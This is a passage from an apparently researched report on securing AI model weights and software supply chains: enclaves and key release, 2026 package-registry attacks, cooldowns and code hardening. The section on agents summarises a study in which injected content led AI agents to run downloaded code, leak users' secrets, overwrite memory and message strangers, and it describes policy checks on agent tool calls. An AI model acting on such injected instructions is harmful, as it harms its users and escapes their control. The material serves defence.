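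6. The enclave decrypts the data key with its private key, then decrypts the weights.

The host relays all these messages but cannot use the data key, because the temporary private key never leaves the enclave. If someone on the host starts an altered enclave, its measurements differ, so the KMS rejects its request.

The KMS is the gate here, and it makes one decision from evidence it checks itself. However, the framework cannot stay outside as the web service did, because it needs the unencrypted weights to do the arithmetic. Confidential inference therefore removes the host and its operators from the reach set but leaves PyTorch in it. A smaller inference engine would help for models that can run on one.

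### What remains trusted

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many ways such a system can fail. The components below must all work correctly for the weights to stay secret.

| Component | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Loader, the program in the enclave that decrypts and runs the model | A bug in how it reads requests could let an attacker run code beside the weights |
| Operating system image, including the Linux kernel, Python and PyTorch | A flaw or malicious release in any of it puts hostile code inside the enclave |
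| GPU, its firmware and its driver | A flaw could expose the GPU's memory or turn debugging back on |
| Chip vendor and, in some clouds, the provider's hypervisor | A flaw could break the isolation, and a stolen signing key would allow false attestations |
| KMS and everyone who can change its rules | Anyone who can add a rule can give themselves the key |
| Build environment | Malware could enter the image before anyone measures it |

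GPUs complicate the isolation because the weights have to move from the main processor to a separate device. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE, and the processor and GPU can encrypt the traffic between them. With older GPUs, the operator can attach the GPU so that only the enclave can access it, but the traffic is unencrypted and the paper describes this setup as not fully secure.

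Dependence on the chip vendor is a practical risk. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that in April 2026 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed a way for a malicious cloud host to read protected memory on AMD server processors and forge attestations. AMD issued firmware updates. A forged attestation is especially serious because the KMS would send the key to whoever presented it.

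The KMS can be the weakest part. The most convenient option is the cloud provider's service, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights, edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. A KMS on the model owner's own machine avoids this, but the owner has to build it securely and write the code that checks attestations, which is easy to get wrong. Running the KMS inside the enclave is also possible, though difficult if the enclave has no permanent storage. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

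If a company fixes a flaw in the enclave software but forgets to remove the old version's measurements from the KMS, an attacker can still start the old version, get the key in the approved way and then exploit the flaw.

### How a shared build system defeats separation

Attestation shows that the enclave is running the image the company approved, but not that the image is free of malware. Suppose one build server produces both the web service and the enclave image, and a compromised package on that server adds malicious code to the enclave image. The company then measures that image and enters the measurements in the KMS. The hardware correctly attests the malicious image, and the KMS releases the key to it.

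Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the build environment as an extremely fruitful target for this reason. They cite a 2016 talk showing that tools for building Intel SGX enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. They advise starting the image from an empty container and adding only the libraries the enclave needs. They also suggest that several parties build the image independently and compare the results, which works only if every step, from compiling to packaging, gives identical output each time.

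Two builds on separate servers can still share a weakness if they install the same packages. An attacker who compromises one compiler or packaging tool may get into both images, and comparing them would show no difference. The gate and the web service should therefore run on different machines and share as few build tools and publishers as possible.

### Tinfoil's smaller firmware

Tinfoil's *Shrinking the Complexity Risks in AI Cloud Deployments* (2025) describes how the company has tried to shorten the list of trusted components. Tinfoil runs AI models in enclaves for customers who do not want the operator to see their data. It says that its inference servers have no remote access, even for its own staff, and that its security-sensitive code is open source. Unlike Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Tinfoil's enclaves do not rely on a closed-source hypervisor. Unlike Microsoft's, they do not rely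 on a closed-source paravisor, a layer of the cloud provider's software that runs inside the protected virtual machine, beneath the customer's operating system.

In October 2026, Tinfoil announced in *Less Is More* that it had replaced a million lines of firmware, the first software that runs when a virtual machine starts, with 300 lines of assembly language. The new code works only on Tinfoil's own machines, so it doesn't have to support the many kinds that general-purpose firmware does. The figures deserve some caution because Tinfoil is describing its own product, but the approach is plausible. *Oak stage0* (Saar and Hui, 2025) also presented a simplified firmware for protected virtual machines.

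The firmware was only one part of the trusted code. Tinfoil still uses a minimal version of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, with a stripped-down kernel, because GPU workloads need its drivers and packages. Even that kernel is much larger than 300 lines, and the trusted code also includes the inference server. The million-to-300 ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much the trusted code shrank as a whole. Replacing the firmware was still worthwhile if it dealt directly with a potentially hostile host.

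### Whether the complexity has only moved

An obvious objection to all these designs is that the complexity still exists somewhere. Tinfoil says it moved the firmware's complexity out of runtime and into the files its build produces, which the attestation then measures. VECODI's inference library is as long as before, and the export tool's web service still has 120 packages.

The objection is correct about the amount of code, but what the code can do matters more to an attacker. The web service can no longer release keys, which is a gain. Tinfoil's build tools finish before the customer's data arrives, so a hostile host has less running code to attack. But the tools can still change the image, so the move does little against a malicious release of one of them. VECODI's library can no longer reach the device's keys but can still reach the weights.

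In their study of AI agents, Pirch and colleagues state that moving functions out of a trusted core improves security only if the moved code has fewer privileges and something checks its requests to the core. Otherwise, the design "merely relocates complexity without reducing authority."

Nanobot, one of the agents tested in the study, has a core of fewer than 6,000 lines, with most of its functions in separate tools. Of the 16 attacks in the study, seven succeeded against Nanobot, eight failed and one did not apply. All five attacks on its sandbox failed, including attempts to rewrite the agent's own code and read its credentials. But the researchers could still make it download and run new code, reveal one user's secret to another, overwrite its own memory files and send messages to strangers. The small core probably made the code easier to review, but it did not stop tools and users from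 sharing the same files and conversation context.

Seven of the 16 attacks also worked against IronClaw, an agent designed for security, although four of the others did not apply to it. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, the original and largest of these projects. These counts are a poor basis for ranking the projects, because the attacks differ greatly in severity and the researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts.

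### A trusted core for agents

If any web page an agent reads can manipulate its language model, the checks on the agent's actions need to be somewhere the model cannot influence. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes a system called Omega that puts those checks outside the agent. Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine and uses a feature of AMD's processors to divide the machine into privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level and controls the other levels' access to memory. The software that manages storage, the GPU and the agents runs at the second level. The agents and the language model run at the third level, and the agents have no direct network access.

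To use a tool, an agent has to call a function in the management software. That software checks the request against a policy and either forwards it or returns an error. Policies can restrict which tools an agent may use, with what arguments and how often. For instance, a policy can allow a shopping agent to buy only one item, so a hidden instruction to buy a second one fails. It can also require the user's permission for each bank transfer. The agent cannot use a tool that the policy does not mention.

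Besides attesting the virtual machine, Omega gives the user a signed report after a task that covers the agent's code, the model, the policy, the input and the result. The researchers used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to prove that a valid report can only come from a genuine Omega system that did the computation. The proof covers the protocol and assumes that the hardware's attestations are correct. It does not show that the code is free of bugs.

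In tests with web-based tasks, each step took 5% to 20% less time than with a separate protected virtual machine for each agent, but 36% longer on average than with ordinary containers and an unprotected GPU. These measurements come from a prototype that did not yet include the trusted startup process or the hardware privilege levels, which are the system's most important barrier. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03%.

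The trusted part is also not very small. The researchers built the second level on Linux and wrote the orchestrator, which enforces the policies, in Python. Any package the orchestrator imports could therefore replace the policy check. The monitor would not prevent this, because it protects memory and does not check tool requests.

That risk may be acceptable for ordinary actions, such as limiting purchases. For a critical action, it is safer to keep the gate as well. An agent can prepare an export request and the orchestrator can forward it, but the gate should still require two approvers' signatures. Omega's policies can require the user's permission, but the answer goes through the orchestrator, so an attacker who controlled the orchestrator could fake the answer, though not a signature made on an approver's own device.

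## Controlling which software may enter and run

The gate that releases the model keys needs a cryptography library to check the approvers' signatures, and that library's maintainers will keep publishing updates. Some updates will fix flaws, so the company cannot refuse them all. But any update could also be malicious, so the company needs to check updates from the public registry before they reach the running gate.

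### One update, from the registry to the running program

Suppose the maintainers upload a new version to PyPI on a Monday. The server that builds the gate cannot reach PyPI and downloads packages only from an internal mirror, a server where the company keeps its own copies. A package's presence on the mirror proves little about it, but every download passes through one point where the company can apply rules. The mirror can also reserve the names of internal packages, which would have stopped the 2022 attack on PyTorch's nightly builds. Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) describes a similar checkpoint that applies a company's rules to npm packages before they reach a laptop, a build server or a coding agent. A mirror that copies whatever the registry publishes will copy malware too, and may keep serving it after the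 registry deletes the original.

The mirror holds the new version back for a cooldown of, say, seven days. By the next Monday, the company knows that nobody has reported malware in the version during its first week in public. A backdoor that stays hidden for longer gets through. The company also needs a reliable release date. GitHub told Help Net Security that its firewall takes the date from the package's metadata and that the registry is responsible for that metadata.

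The company then adds the version to its lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the gate needs. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if it differs from the listed hash. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the company listed it, but the file may have been malicious from the start. In September 2026, for example, an attacker put a malicious loader called GHAPPIER into an npm package. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the security company CloudSEK advised treating any lock file that pinned the bad version as a sign of compromise.

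The next check verifies the package's signature and provenance. Provenance is signed evidence of who built the package, from what source and by what process. If the company requires provenance, the check stops an attacker who uploads a package from a laptop with a stolen publishing password, but not one who has taken over the project's build process.

Somebody then reviews the changes since the version in use. They should read the published package as well as the source on GitHub, because the LiteLLM malware of March 2026 was only in the package. A review can still miss malicious code because attackers work hard to hide it, as with the GHAPPIER loader, which was one line in a 99-kilobyte file.

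XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, is a harder case. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021, while other accounts, probably also fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. In February 2024 Jia Tan, by then a maintainer, released a version with a backdoor hidden in two files that looked like test data. An AI model can now read every changed line of every update, which few companies could afford to pay people to do, but it could still miss a backdoor hidden this well.

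After the review, a named person approves this version, by its hash, for use in the gate. The company blocks all software it has not individually approved, a rule called allow-by-exception that the SL5 security standard for AI developers also requires. npm 12 applies the same principle to installation scripts, which no longer run unless a developer approves them and saves the approvals in the project's settings (The Hacker News, *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Approval proves only that someone with the right credentials agreed, so an attacker can get around it by stealing an account or misleading an approver. Blocking installation scripts also would not have stopped GHAPPIER or the MemTensor malware, because neither did anything during installation.

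The last check happens when the gate starts. The machine computes the hash of the gate's complete image and refuses to start it unless the hash is on the approved list. Without this check, someone could bypass all the earlier ones by copying an unapproved file onto the machine. Chaudhuri and colleagues build on a system of this kind called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the software that runs programs in Google's data centres.

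The check has to cover the whole image because a list of approved programs would include Python, and Python will run any script. Such a list would not have stopped the malicious startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8. It can still be useful against other attacks. The worm that spread from the npm package keyv in August 2026 downloaded Bun, a separate program for running JavaScript, to execute its payload, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. A server that allowed only approved programs would have blocked Bun, but the attacker could have written the payload for a program already on the server.

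### How a package gets its signature

Developers used to sign software with a private key that they kept for years. Hugging Face offers this for models, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that few people use it, probably because looking after a key is laborious and easy to get wrong. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with one that exists for a single release. Registries combine it with trusted publishing, which replaces the stored publishing password in much the same way. On npm, a release from GitHub works like this:

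1. The release job starts. GitHub gives it an identity token, a short-lived signed statement that names the repository, the branch and the workflow file (the job's written instructions).
2. The job creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore with an identity token. Sigstore returns a certificate that links the key to that repository and workflow.
3. The job signs the package's hash and provenance, then discards the private key. The signature goes into a public log, where the maintainers can look for releases they did not make.
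4. The job sends npm an identity token. npm compares it with the repository and workflow file that the maintainers registered in advance, and returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

GitHub (2025) made trusted publishing generally available on npm in July 2025, with automatic provenance for packages whose source is public. If a project uses trusted publishing and deletes its old passwords, a compromised scanner such as Trivy has no long-lived publishing password to steal.

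SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for judging how far to trust provenance. Build Level 1 requires only that provenance exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing key. npm's automatic provenance reaches Level 2, according to SLSA (2026). That is enough to expose an impostor package, because its publisher cannot produce provenance that names the real repository. GitHub projects can reach Level 3 by running their releases through a shared workflow, but they must then trust whoever controls that workflow.

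### Valid signatures on malicious releases

In the TanStack attack of May 2026, the attackers' code entered the real release job through a shared cache. According to SLSA, the code then searched the build machine's memory, found the job's identity token and used it to sign and publish 84 malicious packages. Their provenance listed the right repository, workflow and branch, and was indistinguishable from that of a legitimate release.

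Some reports said the packages had valid Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project replies that the build service did not meet the Level 3 requirements, and that a compliant service would have blocked the attack because it would not have let one build alter another's cache. The project is defending its own framework, but its argument is sound for TanStack. In June 2026 GitHub closed this route by default by stopping less trusted jobs from changing the cache they share with other workflows.

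Isolation would not have stopped GHAPPIER. The attacker had access to the maintainer's account for 105 minutes, put the loader into the main branch and changed the release workflow to publish without approval. The build service then ran the repository's workflow as written. As CloudSEK points out, provenance shows where an artefact was built, but not whether its source was trustworthy.

Stricter checks could have helped against two other attacks in 2026. In June, attackers used a maintainer's account at Red Hat to publish more than 30 npm packages. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that they put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches and left the protected main branch untouched. npm accepted the workflow because trusted publishing checked its filename but not its branch. The provenance recorded the temporary branch, but nobody checked that record.

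In the keyv attack, the first malicious versions had valid provenance because they came from the project's real workflow. The worm then used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of other maintainers' packages, typically without provenance. Endor Labs had verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages at the time of its report.

| Attack in 2026 | What the provenance showed | A check that could have caught it |
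|---|---|---|
| Later victims of the keyv worm, August | Usually there was none | Refuse a version without provenance if earlier versions had it |
| Red Hat, June | A temporary branch | Accept only releases from the main branch |
| TanStack, May | The expected repository, workflow and branch | Raise an alarm if a failed job has published a package |
| GHAPPIER, September | The real repository, with the attacker's commit | Raise an alarm if someone changes the release workflow |

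The checks for TanStack and GHAPPIER use information from outside the provenance. Both TanStack jobs that published malware failed because a test detected a problem, but by then the stolen token had already been used to publish the malware. According to SLSA, standard tools for checking provenance do not check whether the job succeeded.

Independent rebuilds, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for enclave images, offer stronger protection against a hijacked build. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have reached a second builder, and a company can install the rebuilt package instead of the original. A rebuild does not help when the malicious code is in the source, as with GHAPPIER. SLSA's newer Source Track partly addresses this by recording whether a change went through the project's required review.

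### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

A flaw made public in October 2026 made it possible to publish someone else's package without stealing anything. When maintainers set up trusted publishing, npm recorded their repository by name, as "owner/repository". GitHub also gives each repository and owner a permanent number, and the identity token contains both. However, npm did not check these numbers until the first successful release from that repository. If the maintainers renamed, moved or deleted the repository before that release, anyone could create a new one under the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and receive a publishing credential for the package.

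Bloom Security tested the attack on its own package and found more than 1,500 packages vulnerable to it. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) notes that these packages had a little over a million downloads a month in total, or several hundred each on average. A release made this way came with valid provenance that named the attacker's repository. A company that checked only for valid provenance would have accepted it, and one that compared the repository's name with its records might have too if it still had the old name on file. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

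*GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (Lakshmanan, 2026) reports that the attack worked only if the registered repository had never published a version of the package. Most maintainers who release regularly from that repository were therefore safe, and the likely victims were people who had set up trusted publishing but not used it.

GitHub, which owns npm, announced its fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report of 6 June. An unused configuration now expires 48 hours after it is created, and the first successful release ties the configuration to what npm's documentation calls the repository's "immutable identity". A GitHub spokesperson told Help Net Security that this limits the risk of trusting a name that changes ownership.

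GitHub (2026) had already announced in April that the tokens its jobs use to sign in to cloud services would include permanent numbers, because the new owner of a recycled name could otherwise get into the old owner's cloud resources. npm had the same weakness for about five more months.

### Anthropic's admission system

In *Scalably Securing Third-party Dependencies in Large Codebases*, a talk at the BSidesSF security conference, Edher and Norman (2025), both from the security team at the AI company Anthropic, described how the company controls outside packages. They argued that supply-chain attacks had become the most effective way into highly secured environments because the other ways in had become harder. They used the XZ backdoor to show why checking provenance is not enough. A legitimate maintainer released it, so its origin would have looked correct.

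They also argued that schemes such as SLSA fit varied, research-driven infrastructure poorly. A product team can build its services the same way each time and require provenance for every part, but researchers may try a new library and drop it the same day, and their experiments can mix Python packages, compiled GPU code and container images from many different build systems. A cluster that accepted only packages with good provenance would probably block a lot of harmless software and still let in a backdoor like the one in XZ.

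Anthropic therefore built Dependent, an admission control system that governs third-party packages across its training and inference clusters. The system requires a decision on each package before it can enter, whichever build system it came from, and that decision can take the package's contents into account. The team wanted to do this without halting research. According to a customer story by Socket, Anthropic had earlier relied on manual review, which Edher found increasingly time-consuming. Anthropic then used Socket's scanner to automate part of the work.

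A company that wants a similar system could set stricter rules for packages closer to a critical action. On a research machine with no weights or credentials, a package might be admitted automatically after a clean scan and a short cooldown. A package for the gate would also need a person's approval. The rules have to cover AI agents too, since they now install many of the packages. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting transitive dependencies. Bloom sells protection against this, so the figures may be high, but no team could review even a tenth of that number by hand. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that Bloom caught a customer's agent trying to install one of the packages open to the npm flaw.

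### How long to wait

Cooldowns have become common because they take little effort and would have stopped most of the recent attacks. *Engineering trust in an autonomous world* (2026), by the data company Labelbox, reports that strict version limits kept the malicious LiteLLM releases out of the company's systems in March. Labelbox then added a mandatory cooldown for all new dependencies in case those limits failed. In July, GitHub gave Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, a default cooldown of three days.

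A delay of *d* days blocks malicious releases that someone detects within *d* days. One day would have been enough for both LiteLLM attacks, for Telnyx and for Tensorlake. It would also have been enough for TanStack, where an outside researcher noticed the malware within twenty minutes, according to AppSec Santa (2026). PyTorch's impostor package was available for about five days, the XZ backdoor lasted about five weeks, and the SolarWinds malware went unnoticed for months. Google's threat analysts report that people usually discover malicious open-source packages much faster than traditional supply-chain compromises. *Dependency Security*, a guide for developers, estimates that a seven-day cooldown could have prevented eight of the ten major attacks of 2025. Such counts are probably too favourable, because they leave out attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

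Detection also has to lead to removal. The GHAPPIER version was the newest release for about 36 minutes, and eleven days after the attack there was still no public advisory. If the malicious version had stayed on npm, a company with a seven-day cooldown could have installed it a week later, during the 36 minutes when it was the newest version old enough to pass the cooldown.

The cost of a cooldown is that fixes wait as well. Let *m* be the number of malicious releases a service would otherwise install per year, and *F(d)* the share that someone detects and removes within *d* days. Let *k* be the number of fixes per year for flaws that an attacker could reach, and *e* the chance per day that someone exploits one of those flaws while the fix waits. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then roughly

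*m* × (1 − *F(d)*) + *k* × *e* × *d*.

The next table shows expected attacks per year across 100 services like the 120-package one in the earlier example. It assumes a 0.1% chance of a malicious release per package, so *m* is 0.12. It also assumes ten relevant fixes a year and a 0.05% daily chance of exploitation. All these inputs, including the detection rates, are illustrative.

| Cooldown | Malicious releases detected in time | Attacks if fixes wait | Attacks if fixes wait and exploitation is ten times as fast | Attacks if fixes skip the cooldown |
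|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 day | 80% | 2.9 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 days | 90% | 2.7 | 16.2 | 1.2 |
| 7 days | 95% | 4.1 | 35.6 | 0.6 |
| 14 days | 97% | 7.4 | 70.4 | 0.4 |

When attackers are slow to exploit flaws, delaying updates by one to three days works best, even if the delay applies to all updates. When they are fast, a three-day delay on all updates is worse than no delay. AI makes fast exploitation a practical concern. Once a fix is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, and an AI model can do that comparison and help write an attack. Labelbox warns of agents that search dependencies and build systems for weak points and automate exploitation.

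Security fixes therefore need a way around the cooldown, and Dependabot lets them through immediately. The last column of the table is optimistic because it leaves out attackers who abuse this exception. Anyone who controls a package can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. A safer rule would require a public advisory from someone other than the publisher and admit only the exact version listed in it. The company should still check the hash and provenance and have someone read the changes, which are often short in a security fix. If this takes too long, the company can copy the corrected lines into the version it already uses or switch off the affected feature for a few days.

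Some people object that cooldowns work only because others don't use them. If everyone waited a week, nobody would run the new version during that week, and people would discover the malware a week later. The objection has some force, since people found the March LiteLLM attack because the package crashed on a user's machine, and Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found the XZ backdoor because it affected performance.

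But automated scanners can check a release within minutes of publication, however long users wait to install it. Since September 2026, npm maintainers who hold releases for a final human approval can approve them only after malware scanning has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Companies can also install new versions immediately on test machines that hold no secrets and monitor what they do. That would preserve some, but not all, of the detection that early users now provide. The SolarWinds malware lay dormant for up to two weeks on the machines it reached, so a week of monitoring might have revealed nothing.

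### Which defences to adopt first

Few organisations can adopt all these measures at once. Hamer and colleagues tried to rank defensive tasks by how much they would have helped in three well-known cases: SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils. They identified 114 distinct attack techniques in 106 reports on these cases. They then matched the techniques to 73 tasks from ten security frameworks, using four methods: existing links between frameworks, answers from a language model, a published list of mitigations, and recommendations in the reports themselves. They kept the 235 matches on which at least three methods agreed. Only three of the methods could cover tasks missing from all ten frameworks, so for those tasks they required just two to agree.

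A task's score is the number of cases it helps against multiplied by the number of techniques it counters. Role-based access control, which gives people only the permissions their job requires, counters 30 techniques across all three cases, so it scores 90.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 90 |
| System monitoring | 87 |
| Boundary protection, such as firewalls | 75 |
| Monitoring changes to settings | 33 |
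| Automated scanning of development and production systems | 27 |
| Updating dependencies | 18 |
| Security review of the design | 18 |
| Controlling where information may flow | 15 |
| Protecting stored information | 12 |
| Fixing flaws in order of risk | 12 |

Most of these are general security measures, not defences specific to the supply chain. SLSA included only 7% to 9% of the tasks that would have helped, depending on the case, partly because it covers the integrity of builds and leaves the rest to other frameworks. A company therefore cannot rely on SLSA alone. None of the ten frameworks included adopting updates in stages, although Debian, a Linux distribution, did this and reduced the number of systems that the XZ backdoor reached.

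The scores are a rough guide. They give a task the same credit for slightly hindering a technique as for blocking it, which favours broad measures such as monitoring. Three cases are also a small sample, and none was a worm that spread through a package registry. For a critical action, a narrow measure such as an approved list of hashes may be worth more than a general ranking suggests.

Even so, access control is a good place to start because it protects all the other checks. LiteLLM's approval rules failed in October 2026 because one stolen token could switch them off. Anyone who can edit the mirror's rules, shorten the cooldown or add a hash to the approved list is in the gate's reach set. Such changes should need two people, and neither should be able to remove that requirement alone.

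## Hardening the remaining code in stages

Removal, separation and admission checks still leave some outside code in the gate's reach set. The gate needs a cryptography library, a language runtime and a kernel, and any machine that runs a large model also needs GPU software. A company can harden this code, which means making it more difficult to exploit while keeping it in place. Hardening mostly protects against accidental flaws, so the company still needs admission checks to guard against malicious releases.

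### Where to start

The best code to harden first has a lot of authority over the critical action, reads input from strangers and is short. Authority and exposure determine how much harm a flaw could do, and size largely determines how much work the code takes to harden. The table applies these criteria to the export system.

| Component | Authority | Exposure | Size | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
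| Gate's message reader | Model keys | Every export request | A few dozen lines | First |
| Gate's cryptography library | Could accept forged approvals | Signatures from outside | Large, but the gate uses few functions | Second |
| Loader for model files | Unencrypted weights | Files from other organisations | A few hundred lines | Third |
| PDF parser in its own process | Little outside that process | Documents from strangers | Large | Later, since isolation already limits the harm |
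| Kernel under the gate | Everything on the machine | Network traffic | Millions of lines | Restrict and patch |
| GPU driver and firmware | Weights in GPU memory | Any program that uses the GPU | Large and partly closed | Restrict and patch |

The kernel has more authority than the message reader but is hardened later because a company could spend years on it without finishing. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, from the newsletter astrangeattractor, likewise treats small, widely used code bases as the lower-risk place to begin formal verification. It counts anything under 200,000 lines as small, a limit far above what a gate should need.

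Each component then goes through the stages below, usually the cheapest first, until the next stage would cost more than the remaining risk justifies.

### Restricting privileges and disabling features

Linux lets a process permanently give up system calls, files and network access that it does not need. The message reader only has to receive bytes and pass on a result, so the developer can run it in a process that cannot open files or start programs. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the reader then gains very little. Adding these restrictions takes hours or days and requires no library changes, but it does not fix the flaw.

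Disabling a feature often fails to keep attackers away from its code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes how Anthropic used its model Claude to examine 25 projects and reported 493 issues. One was in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines. Without logging in, an attacker could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a new signature algorithm, even if the administrator had excluded that algorithm, because OpenSSH processed the key before checking whether its type was allowed. Version 10.5 made the check earlier, but a client could still get past it by misstating the key's type. Version 10.6 put checks inside the parser and reduced the code reachable before login by about a fifth.

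Settings can also cancel each other out. Claude found 94 combinations that silently disabled a security control. In one server, a 21-year-old conflict between two settings removed the requirement for client certificates, so the server accepted connections from anyone. A company should therefore test each restriction by attempting what it forbids, on a machine configured exactly as in production.

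TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports Anthropic's argument that a smaller attack surface reduces the risk from all the unknown flaws in the code at once. This is true of code that attackers can no longer reach. But the gate cannot switch off its signature check, and no restriction on the process helps if the check accepts a forged signature, so code like this is worth searching for flaws.

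### Fuzzing and review

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Coverage-guided fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it to produce more inputs. Once someone has written the test program, fuzzing takes mostly computer time.

Fuzzing guarantees nothing about inputs it did not try. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026) describes a flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, that only a very specific sequence of operations triggers. Tests could have run every line and taken every branch without revealing it. Claude found it, and Anthropic says triggering it requires a conceptual understanding of the compression method.

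A fuzzer also misses flaws that cause no visible failure, and these may include the worst flaws in a gate. Anthropic's (2026) public list of disclosed vulnerabilities includes one in the cryptography library wolfSSL that let anyone forge signatures in one scheme by setting both numbers in the signature to zero. If the gate had used that scheme, an attacker could have approved any export while the program appeared to work normally.

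Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, in which software breaks its own implicit rules without crashing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs and tried four methods of finding them. In half of the trials, they also told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow.

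| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which solves for inputs that reach a given path | 0 | 2 confirmed, though the model spotted 13 by reading |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |

Writing down the rules the code must follow nearly doubled what code review found. Nobody could write a complete list for PyTorch, but it is easy for a small gate, whose rules fit on a page. The gate must check that each request has valid signatures from two different people and has not been used before.

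The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs without the rules, but recent models had memorised many of the older bugs from training. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Mythos 5.2 found five and the older Claude Opus 4.5 found one. A review that finds no bugs is therefore weak evidence that the code has none, even with a current model.

According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), finding a vulnerability worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars, and it may not be severe. A company can afford that for a gate or a loader. If the search keeps finding memory errors in the same parser, the company should consider replacing the parser instead of fixing the errors one at a time.

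### Rewriting exposed parts in a memory-safe language

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the area it set aside for some data, or uses an area it has already released. Attackers can often use such errors to take control of the program. Rust prevents most of them, either by refusing to compile the code or by stopping the program before the bad access. Rewriting code in Rust therefore removes most of these errors, including those nobody has found. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, largely because its developers wrote new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone.

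Rust's protection has gaps. Code that works directly with hardware or another program's memory needs "unsafe" sections, which the compiler does not fully check. Anthropic's list includes a high-severity memory error in Firecracker, a Rust program that runs small virtual machines. The error could let a virtual machine write outside its permitted memory on the host. Rewriting code in Rust also leaves logic errors. Eight of the 21 bugs in the logic-bug study were in image-png, a Rust library.

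An AI model can translate a parser quickly, but the company then has to test and maintain the result like any other in-house replacement. The rewrite should cover only the part that reads outside input. Formal proof is a sensible next step if the code is short and seldom changes, and if a single remaining flaw could expose the keys.

### Proving chosen properties

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step of the proof.

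The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel whose developers proved that its C code meets a detailed specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 435 lines of code per person-year, or about two per working day. At the same rate, VECODI's 1,523 trusted lines would take three and a half person-years, and the half a million lines that PyTorch gains in an average year would take about 1,150 person-years.

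Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so each already had fuzz tests. The work went roughly like this:

1. The team started from a fuzz test, a small program that passes input to one part of a library.
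2. Claude restated the test as a property of the compiled program. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepted or rejected it.
4. If a bug made the property false, Claude patched the library and proved the patched version.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points and took a few weeks. The proofs treat each program as single-threaded and running on a RISC-V processor, with a simplified model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory.

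Years of fuzzing had missed some of the bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists an image decoder failure that occurred only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, and a counter that could fall below zero and cause an out-of-bounds write during decompression. Where Claude had to patch a library before proving it, users get the proved version only after the library's maintainers adopt and release the patch.

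| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | One kernel, 8,700 lines of C | 239 entry points in 123 libraries |
| Property | The code does what its specification requires | The program does not crash or misuse memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 180 million |
| Effort | 20 person-years | A few weeks |

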